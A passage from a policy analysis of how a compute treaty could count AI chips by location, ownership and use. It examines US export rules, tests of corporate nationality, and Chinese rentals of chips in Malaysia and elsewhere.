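Most large deliveries could avoid the allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company's licensed chips counted against the host country until the company won approval as a "validated end user". Its later deliveries fell under separate limits, whose size depended on where the company was headquartered and which kind of approval it sought.

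| Route into a capped country | Limit, in H100s | Counted against the country? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 for the country, 2025–2027 | Yes |
| Small orders | About 1,700 per owner each year | No |
| National approval, for companies from outside the embargoed group | Per company and country, from about 40,000 in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
| Universal approval, for companies from the United States or the 18 allies | A share of the company's own chips | No |

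With ten small buyers, two companies with national approval at their maximum and four US companies that each placed 140,000 chips there, a country could have this many by the end of 2027:

50,000 + (10 × 1,700 × 3) + (2 × 320,000) + (4 × 140,000) ≈ 1,300,000

That is 26 times its supposed cap. The Bureau intended the allocation to be tight because it wanted companies to accept its security conditions in return for approval. The figure of 50,000 never served as a ceiling on a country's compute, so a negotiator who used it as one would be misapplying it.

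Each exemption also favoured a different arrangement. The allowance for small orders favoured many separate buyers, since ten buyers could together receive about as many chips over three years as the whole country could under licence. To stop a company from ordering through subsidiaries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* gave a single allowance to the ultimate parent that owned the chips. But an owner headquartered in the United States or an allied country could count a delivery against the allowance of the chips' operator instead. One American owner could therefore have supplied dozens of small operators with up to 1,700 chips each a year.

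National approval did not limit the number of companies per country, so a government that wanted more compute could sponsor a second or third applicant. The government first needed an arrangement with the United States, and each company had to pass security and ownership checks. Universal approval made it valuable for a company to have its headquarters in an allied country. The next section covers the legal tests for what counts as such a headquarters.

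Location and headquarters both mattered for the closest allies too. A company in Germany could receive chips without a licence only if its ultimate parent was also from the group. For companies that had no approval, the rule didn't always rank the two tests. An American company ordering chips for Malaysia fell under both the paragraph that presumed approval for US-headquartered companies and the one that denied licences for Malaysia once the allocation was full.

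The rule set no quota on rented compute but restricted one use of it. An approved company needed permission to rent out chips to a customer headquartered outside the allied group for training a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rental of 24,000 H100s for three months in the earlier example would have exceeded that threshold. But a laboratory from a capped country could rent any number of chips in Germany for smaller training runs, or to run finished models, without using its country's allocation.

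The Bureau still enforces the headquarters test for Chinese companies, but not the rest. The test dates from November 2023, and the Diffusion Rule only moved part of it to another paragraph, but some exporters wondered whether the Bureau had stopped enforcing it too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters still need a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the company is.

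### How much an American company could place abroad

The limits on companies with universal approval are the closest the rule came to the multiple ledgers described above. The Bureau of Industry and Security measured them against all the advanced chips that a company owned together with its parents and subsidiaries. For an American company with 2 million H100-equivalents they work out as follows:

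| Where the chips are | Most the company could place there | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| Outside the United States and the 18 allies | 25% | 500,000 |
| In any one country in that last group | 7% | 140,000 |

The company therefore had to keep at least a million chips at home. The rule counted the company's total by ownership and the part abroad by location. A chip in Malaysia counted toward all three limits, so it would make no sense to add the limits together, just as it makes no sense to add the ledgers.

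The company would have needed at least four host countries to place the full 500,000 chips outside the allied group, and no single host could have seized more than 140,000 of them. The rule also required approved companies to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips", one of the few provisions that directly addressed control. But the 7% cap applied to each company separately, and nothing limited the combined total that several companies could build in one country.

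Because the limits were shares, a company could raise its limits abroad by adding chips in the United States. If it added 100,000 there, its limit for Malaysia would rise from 140,000 to 147,000. The limits covered only chips that the company owned, so it could also have sold its 140,000 Malaysian chips to an approved local company, rented them back, and installed another 140,000 of its own. The rule required both the owner and the operator to have approval.

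Limits like these would be of little use to B. Suppose a single firm owned all 900,000 of A's H100-equivalents, and H were a capped country under the US rule. Site 2 would hold 11% of the firm's total, already above the 7% limit, so the firm couldn't build the fifth site in H. But it could build that site, or ten like it, in A, which would also raise its allowance in H. The rule protected America's lead by keeping chips at home, whereas B wants to limit how many chips A's firms own anywhere. A treaty would have to set the limits as absolute amounts rather than as percentages to give B that.

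### The dispute over the country caps

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the allied list, which left Poland and 16 others with a cap or stricter limits. The Union has a single market, but a German company that received chips under the exemption had to certify that it wouldn't pass them to a company in Poland without American permission. A treaty that counted by territory could cause similar friction, unless it treated the Union as one party.

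Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the caps would push countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India toward Chinese suppliers. Microsoft had its own sales to protect. When the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, it said the rule would have damaged US relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier.

The rule's defenders disputed the claim that the caps would deprive these countries of AI. The Bureau said the allocation was large enough to develop all but the most advanced models, and companies that needed more could apply for approval. The rule also placed no new restriction on using American models over the internet. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States must not move this technology offshore and that the world's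 AI should run "on American rails".

These answers address access to chips better than they address a country's status. A Polish company could have obtained plenty of chips, but only by opening its records and facilities to American officials. Poland would still have been on the lower list, and the rule gave its reasons only as two general criteria, without applying them to Poland by name. States in a treaty would presumably negotiate their own ceilings, which would remove part of this grievance, though weaker states might feel they had little choice.

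Under the US rule, a capped country could buy Huawei chips without using any of its allocation. The threat to turn to China would have less force against a treaty that counted Chinese chips too.

### The 50% limit on H200 sales to China

A year later the Bureau tried a different kind of cap, which tied China's purchases to America's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review of exports of Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, from the United States to China and Macau. These exports had faced a presumption of denial.

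The exporter has to show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, up to 300,000 could go to China and Macau, which would then have a third of the combined 900,000.

Both sides of this comparison depend on where the chips are delivered. An American company's H200s in Canada don't raise China's import quota. A Chinese company can't use the quota to supply a data centre in Malaysia, because exports to Chinese companies outside China still face a presumption of denial. But H200s in Virginia would presumably count as American even if their operator rented them to a Chinese laboratory. China could then gain compute from chips that also raise its import quota.

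The rule counts shipments since the product's American launch, so a chip stays in the total even after its owner scraps it. Each product has a separate limit, so China's allowance for H200s stops growing once American customers stop buying them, even if those customers buy newer chips instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The 50% limit can't ensure that by itself, since it leaves out Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It does prevent one product from going mainly to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, gave a different defense of the sales in a press release, saying they would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

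Besides meeting the limit, an exporter seeking a licence has to certify that the sale won't delay American orders, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States and list the Chinese customers who will use them remotely. Baker McKenzie says that the easier review appears to be tied to a 25% tariff, which the chips incur when they enter the United States on their way to China. The rule has no expiry date, so the 50% limit remains in force unless the Bureau amends or withdraws it.

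## Deciding the nationality of cloud providers and joint ventures

The ownership and use ledgers require assigning a country to every company that owns or rents chips. Google is easy to assign, but many data centres have partners from several countries. Of the 775 projects that Richardson and colleagues studied, 537 involved a foreign government or company as operator, funder, owner or hardware supplier.

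### Six tests and how to pass them on paper

Negotiators could link a company to a state in at least six ways. Lawyers can often change the result without moving a chip.

| Test | What decides the company's country | A cheap way to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Where it has its legal registration | Register a new company elsewhere |
| Headquarters | Where its top managers run the business | Move a few executives and the board meetings |
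| Ultimate parent | Where the company at the top of the chain has its headquarters | Put a new holding company on top |
| Majority of shares | Where the holders of more than half the shares come from | Keep 49% and find a friendly partner |
| Effective control | Where the people who can direct it come from | Put the veto in a private contract |
| Source of funds | Where most of its money comes from | Send the money through a fund in a third country |

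Effective control can come from a right to appoint directors, a veto over the budget or a golden share, which gives its holder, usually a government, a say in certain decisions however small the stake. In 2021, for example, a Chinese state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and named one of its three directors. That stake would not count under a test based on majority ownership.

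Owners also keep their stakes just below legal thresholds. A 2024 US law treats an app company as controlled by a foreign adversary if investors from such a country hold at least 20% of it. When ByteDance put TikTok's US business into a joint venture in January 2026, it kept 19.9%.

The source of funds is a poor test of nationality by itself, because a company can buy chips with borrowed money. At 2025 prices, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.6 billion. If a bank from B lent 90% of that to a company whose shareholders all came from H, B would have paid for most of the chips without owning any. The bank would normally have little say over them unless the borrower missed its payments. Foreign funding is still a good reason for inspectors to look at the contracts.

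### Barcelona Traction and the place of incorporation

The classic rule on corporate nationality in international law comes from a dispute over Barcelona Traction, Light and Power. The company was founded in Toronto in 1911, supplied power in Catalonia and had mostly Belgian shareholders. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium brought a case against Spain on the shareholders' behalf.

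The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1970. It held that Spain's alleged wrongs had infringed the company's rights, not the shareholders' own, and that the company was Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada. Only Canada could therefore bring a claim for the company, and Canada had stopped pursuing the matter years earlier.

This rule would be easy to apply to a chip register, because anyone can look up where a company is registered, and each company is normally registered in only one place. But the court was deciding which state may bring a claim over an injury to a company, so it didn't need to ask who directs the company's machines. The judges also noted the company's other links with Canada, such as keeping its accounts and share register there, and accepted that courts may disregard a company's separate legal status in special cases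 such as fraud.

Counting chips by where their owner is incorporated would give odd results for cloud companies. GDS and VNET, two large Chinese data centre groups, both have parent companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a British territory. Any chips those parents owned directly would count toward the United Kingdom's total, or toward no country's if the treaty didn't extend to the territory.

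The UN's International Law Commission proposed in its 2006 draft articles on diplomatic protection that a company keep the nationality of the state where it is incorporated unless foreigners control it, it does no substantial business there, and its management and financial control are both in one other state. If all three conditions hold, the company would take the nationality of that other state. This would cover shell companies, but a company could avoid the rule by opening a real office where it is registered.

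Some countries have instead looked to a company's real seat, the place from which its managers run it. The two approaches conflicted when two Germans bought all the shares of Überseering, a Dutch company. German courts considered that it had moved its seat to Germany without registering there, so they refused to let it sue. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that Germany had to recognise it as a Dutch company. If a compute treaty left the definition of a company's nationality to national law, two states could likewise both disown a company's chips, or both claim them.

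### The headquarters test in US export law

US export rules for advanced chips depend on whether a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The place of incorporation mostly doesn't matter under US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates the headquarters test but doesn't define a headquarters or an ultimate parent.

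The November 2026 regulation formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the headquarters test. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the checks it requires on a data centre's customers cover control as well as ownership, which suggests a broad reading of "ultimate parent". A Singaporean company with a Chinese minority shareholder could therefore raise questions if that shareholder also chose the company's managers.

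Companies with an American parent are exempt from the new licence requirement in Malaysia if the exporter files monthly reports, according to National Law Review. The reports must cover the parties to each transaction, their ultimate parents, and the product, quantity and performance of the chips. A ledger of chips by owner would need much the same information. In the United Arab Emirates, however, the exemption covers only transactions between preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight, so a US headquarters isn't enough.

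The November regulation has separate tests for where a chip designer is located and where its parent is headquartered. A count that used both tests would put the same chips in two countries' totals whenever the designer and its parent were in different countries.

### The 50% Affiliates Rule

The United States has a more exact ownership test, but has suspended it. The test applies to the Entity List, which names companies and other bodies that need special export licences because the US government considers them a security or foreign policy risk. Before September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company covered its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless they were also listed. A listed company could therefore keep buying through a new subsidiary until officials added that subsidiary to the list.

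The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together hold at least 50%. In the Bureau's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%. Their stakes total 50%, so the restrictions cover C. If C owns half of Company D, the restrictions cover D as well.

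The listed companies' economic share of D is only:

0.50 × 0.50 = 25%

If D owned half of another company, the restrictions would apply to that company too, although the listed companies' share of it would be only 12.5%. This makes sense for a rule meant to stop evasion, but a treaty that used the same rule to assign chips would count a whole site toward one state's total when investors from that state had supplied only an eighth of the equity.

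The 50% threshold can also count chips twice. If a company from state A and a company from state B each own half of a site, both meet the "at least 50%" test, so every chip there would count toward both states' totals. Changing the test to "more than 50%" would remove the double count, but the chips would then count toward neither state.

If listed companies own less than 50% of a customer, shared directors or a large minority stake only oblige the exporter to investigate further. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) notes that the restrictions don't automatically cover a company that listed firms control through board seats or management rights if they own less than half of it. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, has to find out, get a licence or find an exception. A treaty could copy this last provision, because it discourages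 companies from hiding who owns them.

The Bureau expected the changes to produce about 200 extra licence applications a year. Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* cites the data firm Kharon's analysis that the restrictions could affect thousands of subsidiaries. A trade lawyer told Reuters that listed companies might restructure to avoid the restrictions. China's commerce ministry called the measure "extremely egregious".

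The Affiliates Rule applied for about six weeks. After a trade deal with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. On 5 November 2026 the Bureau extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the extension left the rule in place and unchanged, so the restrictions will return after that date unless the Bureau acts again.

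Crowell & Moring connects the suspension to the trade truce, in which China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals in return. The legal definition of an affiliate had become a subject of trade bargaining. States with compute caps would need to write the definition into the treaty, or one of them could change everyone's totals by redefining the term during a trade dispute.

### Five real arrangements

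Company filings and announcements show how differently the tests can treat the same business:

| Arrangement | Headquarters | Ultimate parent | Majority of shares | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | UAE for the builder, US for the operators | G42 for the builder; OpenAI and Oracle are separate companies | No public breakdown | OpenAI and Oracle |
| G42, with Microsoft as a minority shareholder | UAE | G42 | Probably Emirati | G42's managers, with a Microsoft executive on the board |
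| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | Saudi | Humain's managers |
| Azure in China | China | VNET, managed from Beijing | Chinese shareholders on paper | 21Vianet, with Microsoft's technology |
| DayOne | Singapore | DayOne | No single majority holder | DayOne's managers |

The AI company Humain is the simplest case because it counts as Saudi under every test. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns it, and the oil company Aramco, also controlled by the Saudi state, agreed in October 2025 to seek a minority stake. However, American customers may own chips in Humain's buildings.

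Stargate UAE, the first large cluster planned for the Abu Dhabi campus, is much harder to assign to a country. Its partners said in May 2025 that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank also taking part. They didn't say who would own the chips. On the ownership basis, the chips would count toward the Emirates if G42 buys them and toward the United States if Oracle does. At the density planned for the whole campus, Stargate UAE's one gigawatt would hold about 500,000 B200s, or more than a million H100-equivalents.

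Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, but the companies didn't give the size of the stake. A majority test would ignore this minority stake. If the treaty divided chips by shareholding, Microsoft's percentage of G42's chips would count toward the United States. As part of the deal, the two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances. These assurances may restrict G42 more than one director can, but they wouldn't appear in a share register.

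21Vianet operates Azure in China under Microsoft's brand and signs the contracts with customers. Microsoft licenses the technology to 21Vianet because China restricts foreign ownership of cloud services. Richardson and colleagues class 21Vianet as Chinese and Microsoft as American, so a researcher who went by the brand would wrongly count the operator as American.

The share register is misleading here too. VNET, 21Vianet's parent, controls its licensed Chinese businesses through contracts with their Chinese shareholders instead of owning the shares, a common way for Chinese internet companies to raise foreign money. VNET collects the profits and includes these businesses in its accounts. The majority and headquarters tests agree on China only because VNET's managers work there. If they worked in Singapore, VNET would control the businesses from Singapore even though Chinese shareholders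 owned them.

DayOne was the international arm of GDS until new investors came in. GDS reported that its stake fell to 35.6% at the end of 2024, and it stopped counting DayOne as a subsidiary in its accounts. The company took its new name in January 2025. It is no longer Chinese by headquarters or majority ownership, but dividing chips by shareholding would have attributed 35.6% of any it owned at that point to China. Inspectors would still need to determine the nationality of DayOne's tenants, which matters more because DayOne mainly provides buildings, power and cooling, while the tenants usually bring the servers.

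### Equity share or control

Companies already face this choice when they report greenhouse gas emissions from joint ventures. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used set of standards for such reports, lets them use either method. Under the equity share approach, a company that owns 49% of a power plant reports 49% of its emissions. Under the control approach, the company reports all of the emissions if it controls the plant and none if it doesn't.

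Under the Protocol, a company can define control as either financial or operational. Financial control is the ability to direct a business's financial and operating policies in order to profit from it, and partners that share it report according to their equity shares. Operational control is full authority to introduce and carry out policies at the site, and a partner without it reports nothing, even if it put up half the money.

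Site 3 in the four-site example has 50,000 H100-equivalents, with investors from H holding 51% and investors from B holding 49%. Assume that the majority decides how to run it. The equity shares are:

H: 50,000 × 0.51 = 25,500

B: 50,000 × 0.49 = 24,500

The national totals on the ownership basis then depend on the method, and so does the effect of a small share sale:

| Rule | A | H | B |
|---|---|---|---|
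| Majority control | 900,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Equity share | 900,000 | 25,500 | 224,500 |
| Majority control, after B's investors buy 2% more | 900,000 | 0 | 250,000 |
| Equity share, after the same purchase | 900,000 | 24,500 | 225,500 |

The purchase moves 50,000 H100-equivalents under majority control and 1,000 under equity shares. With equity shares, a government is much less likely to break its cap because of a minor deal between investors, and there is little to gain from stopping at 49%. Suppose B's investors took 49% of ten new ventures the size of Site 3, on top of the original four sites, and investors from H held the rest. B's total would be 200,000 under majority control but 469,500 by equity share, far above its cap of 250,000.

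Equity share has its own loophole, because a contract can divide computing time differently from ownership. B's investors could cut their stake in Site 3 to 10% and sign a contract giving B's laboratory the use of all 50,000 chips. Equity share would then count only 5,000 of them toward B, and majority control would count none. Only the use ledger would show that B's laboratory uses them all.

Both rules also need instructions for chains of ownership. Suppose a holding company owns H's 51% of Site 3, and investors from B own a tenth of that company. B's full equity share is:

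49% + (10% × 51%) = 54.1%

The Affiliates Rule would ignore the extra 5.1%, because B's investors hold less than half of the holding company. An equity count would include it, raising B's share of the chips from 24,500 to 27,050. But the holding company's managers would still come from H and could outvote B's direct investors. An equity share measures who has money in the site, which here differs from who runs it.

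Tracing of ownership should stop at the ultimate parent of each venture partner. All of Google's own chips would then count toward the United States, and a site that Google shared equally with a German company would be split between the United States and Germany. Tracing shares to the last investor would make little sense for large listed companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns more than 1% of many of them. If it held 1% of Google, 50,000 H100-equivalents would count toward Norway, as many as there are at Site 3, even though Norway couldn't tell Google to switch any of them off.

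### Double counting and disclosure

Letting each state choose between control and equity share, as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets companies do, wouldn't work for national caps. If H declared Site 3 by control and B declared it by equity share, they would declare a total of 74,500 chips at a site that has only 50,000. If they swapped methods, H would declare 25,500 and B none, leaving 24,500 uncounted. Either rule counts each chip once if every state uses it and the treaty settles ties.

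Majority control requires less information than equity share. Once inspectors have proof that investors from H hold 51% of the votes, and that no side agreement gives the decisions to someone else, they don't need to know who owns the remaining 49%. Under equity share, they need to know the nationality of every significant partner. If a trust concealed the holders of 20%, inspectors couldn't assign 10,000 of Site 3's chips to any country. But the proof about side agreements may be the hardest to get, since partners can keep a veto or a casting vote in a private contract. Share registers are at least a standard record, even if they list nominees instead of the real owners.

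Equity share is probably the better default for the ownership ledger, because a small transaction can't move a whole site from one country's total to another's, and the other two ledgers already cover seizure and rental. An agreement with only one ledger would have a stronger reason to choose control, since it would have no other way to record who can direct the chips.

### How to settle a tie

Under an equity-share rule, half of a 50–50 venture's chips count toward each partner's state. A treaty based on majority control could assign the site according to which partner has the final say over customers and can stop a computing job. If the operating agreement gave both powers to B's investors, the whole site would count toward B. If each side could block the other, or held one power each, the site would be split equally, so a 50–50 version of Site 3 would add 25,000 H100-equivalents to each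 state's total.

Equity shares don't determine the nationality of the partners. The treaty could use the headquarters of each partner's ultimate parent, defined as the place where the chief executive and most of the senior managers work. If these people were spread across several countries, the treaty could use the place of incorporation, provided a substantial part of the business was there. Otherwise the technical body would have to choose the country where the largest number of senior managers work. Tax treaties also need tie-breakers for companies resident in two countries.

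Undisclosed shares could count toward the host state's total until the partners identify their owners. The host can refuse a building permit or a grid connection to a company that won't name them, and it would have reason to, because the undisclosed shares would count against its own quota. This works only if the host is a party to the agreement.

The partners should file their ownership and operating agreements before they switch on the chips, and a later sale of a stake shouldn't reduce a state's total until the technical body has checked the buyer. Otherwise, B's investors could sell their 49% to a friendly buyer in H the day before the count and buy it back the day after.

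## Chinese use of AI chips in Malaysia and Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia is the best place to test the counting rules on real clusters. Chinese companies rent American-designed chips there, often from cloud firms that are neither Chinese nor American. The evidence is patchy and much of it comes from leaked records and unnamed sources, so plans and allegations need to be separated from installed chips.

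### Why the data centres are in Johor

The Malaysian state of Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, which has excellent internet connections but little spare land or power. Aolani (2026), a cloud company founded in Singapore, says it is expanding in Malaysia because of competitive power costs, available land and government support. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL built its Johor campus on a former oil palm plantation. According to Lowyat.NET's *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, data from the campus travels by fibre to Singapore and then through undersea cables to China.

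Malaysia had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity in mid-November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Much larger figures in the press describe plans. For example, the trade minister's total of 23.5 gigawatts is the maximum demand of 117 projects. Only 55 of them were operating in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

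People in the industry estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) also cites industry and government sources who say that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Johor has roughly 60% of the country's data centres, and if it has the same share of capacity, ByteDance alone would lease about 54% of the national total, more than the half estimated for all Chinese customers combined.

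Not all of this capacity is for AI, either. A source familiar with DayOne, a data centre company formerly owned by GDS, said that TikTok accounts for less than 40% of its bookings and uses ordinary processors there. Converting all of Johor's megawatts into AI chips would therefore overestimate China's share.

### ByteDance's cluster at Aolani

The largest named deal is between ByteDance and Aolani. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 12 March 2026 that the two companies planned to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips, at a likely cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani then had about $100 million worth of hardware, equivalent to some 3,300 H100s at $30,000 each. It had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

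Nobody has confirmed that the full cluster exists. Aolani (2026) announced in September that it expected to install 22,000 more chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of over 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 chips already installed or on order for all its customers, so ByteDance probably didn't have its 36,000 chips by September.

The US regulation of November 2026 has since made the rest harder to finance. Banks paused work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance would use at a Malaysian site, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*. At the cluster's reported price of about $69,000 per chip, the loan would have paid for about 7,000 chips. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders to deliver the project while complying with the new rule.

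### Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed

Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that can't account for some of its imported chips. The records list about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That total greatly overstates completed business because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping entries. The records repeatedly list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company that Alibaba owns, as a customer.

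Some of Apex's contracts match Megaspeed's purchases exactly. One covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips. Another adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). Speedmatrix ordered 249 of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which total 44,820 petaflops at the usual 16-bit rating of 180 petaflops per rack.

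At eight chips per server and 72 per rack, these orders total about 18,000 H200s and 18,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 63,000 H100-equivalents. The matches suggest that Megaspeed was buying to order for Alibaba, but Reuters couldn't establish which deals went through, who used the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary US licences.

The New York Times, citing five people familiar with the arrangement, reported that Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at YTL's campus. YTL called reports that it had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*. It says it provides only space, power, cooling and connectivity. Such a landlord might not know whose work runs on its tenants' machines, so YTL's denial doesn't settle whether Alibaba used the chips.

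Alibaba may also be more than a renter. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computing equipment to Apex as security for its contractual obligations, so Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix defaulted, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed also recorded refundable deposits from March 2025 of about $3.45 million per Blackwell system. Speedmatrix ordered GB300 racks at about $3.8 million each, including extra components, so the deposits could have covered most of the price of similar machines.

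Aolani, by contrast, says its customers don't own its chips or have any claim over them. A count based on ownership would treat the two companies alike unless Megaspeed defaulted, in which case its chips could pass to an Alibaba subsidiary.

### Smaller rentals, and two outside the region

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rents about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and has used them to train AI for finance and science. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought the chips. Indosat is part of the Qatari company Ooredoo's group, so a count by ultimate parent would attribute the chips to Qatar.

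The same newspaper reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, and they used the data on the drives to train AI models. An inspector monitoring internet traffic could have missed the training data, but the rental contract would still have shown who was renting the servers.

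Larger Chinese companies have also trained models in the region. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest large language models, but does not give the number of chips.

Chinese companies rent chips in richer countries too. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan. That is $80,000 per chip, more than the reported hardware cost per chip at Aolani, so Tencent may be renting them for much of their useful life.

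In Norway, ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips owned by the British company Nscale. Nscale's customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales (2026) notes in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Nscale didn't mention ByteDance in its filings for a US stock market listing.

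### Smuggled chips and the C4ADS report

A smuggled chip ends up in China, so it should count toward China's total by both location and use, while a rented chip stays in Malaysia. Investigators of smuggling therefore look for different evidence, such as shipments and Chinese procurement records.

C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They made these purchases within larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Its sources were Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers.

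If each chip cost about $30,000, the shipments would contain about 450 chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China in total, more than a thousand times as many. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. The report is therefore good evidence of how smuggling works, but it can't be used to estimate how many chips are smuggled.

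C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and concluded that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The imports don't prove that anyone diverted the chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) comes closer to proving diversion. It reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, but that link doesn't establish that the chips came through Megaspeed. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under US export law extremely seriously.

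### Which country each deal would count toward

The table uses 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip and assigns owners by their apparent parent company.

| Renter and provider | Status | H100-equivalents | Location | Ownership | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Aolani | Planned, perhaps partly installed | 90,000 | Malaysia | Singapore | China |
| Alibaba, Megaspeed | Matching orders, delivery unconfirmed | 63,000 | Probably Malaysia | Singapore | China |
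| INF Tech, Indosat | Reported in use | 5,800 | Indonesia | Qatar | China |
| Tencent, Japanese provider | Contract signed | 37,500 | Japan | Japan | China |
| ByteDance, Nscale | Reported in use | 5,000 | Norway | United Kingdom | China |

All five count toward China's total by use, but none do by location or ownership. Counting by ownership would assign about 153,000 H100-equivalents to Singapore, which neither hosts nor uses them. If Megaspeed's real owners are mostly Chinese, 63,000 of those would move to China's total. Counting by incorporation would again assign chips to the Cayman Islands, where Aolani's holding company and Alibaba's ultimate parent are incorporated.

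None of the owners in the table is American, so under an ownership count these rentals would use up none of the US quota. The count would therefore give the US government no reason of its own to restrain them. The US government can influence Aolani mainly because Aolani needs American-designed chips.

### How much ByteDance's cluster would add to China's total

China's share in Epoch AI's ownership estimates works out to about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or those rented abroad. Simple arithmetic gives the effect of adding ByteDance's planned cluster:

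36,000 × 2.5 = 90,000 H100-equivalents

90,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 9%

Neither number is certain. According to National Law Review, a B200 scores 36,000 on the US government's performance measure, which makes it worth 2.27 H100s instead of 2.5. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. If that limit applied to Aolani's expected 48,000 chips, ByteDance could rent about 23,500 of them, not 36,000.

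China's own stock of AI chips will also have grown by the time the cluster is complete. In January 2026, Beijing approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Decoder, though the approval doesn't guarantee that the chips will be delivered.

| Assumption | Cluster | China's other chips | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 9% |
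| US performance measure | 82,000 | 1,000,000 | 8% |
| Nvidia's 49% limit applies | 59,000 | 1,000,000 | 6% |
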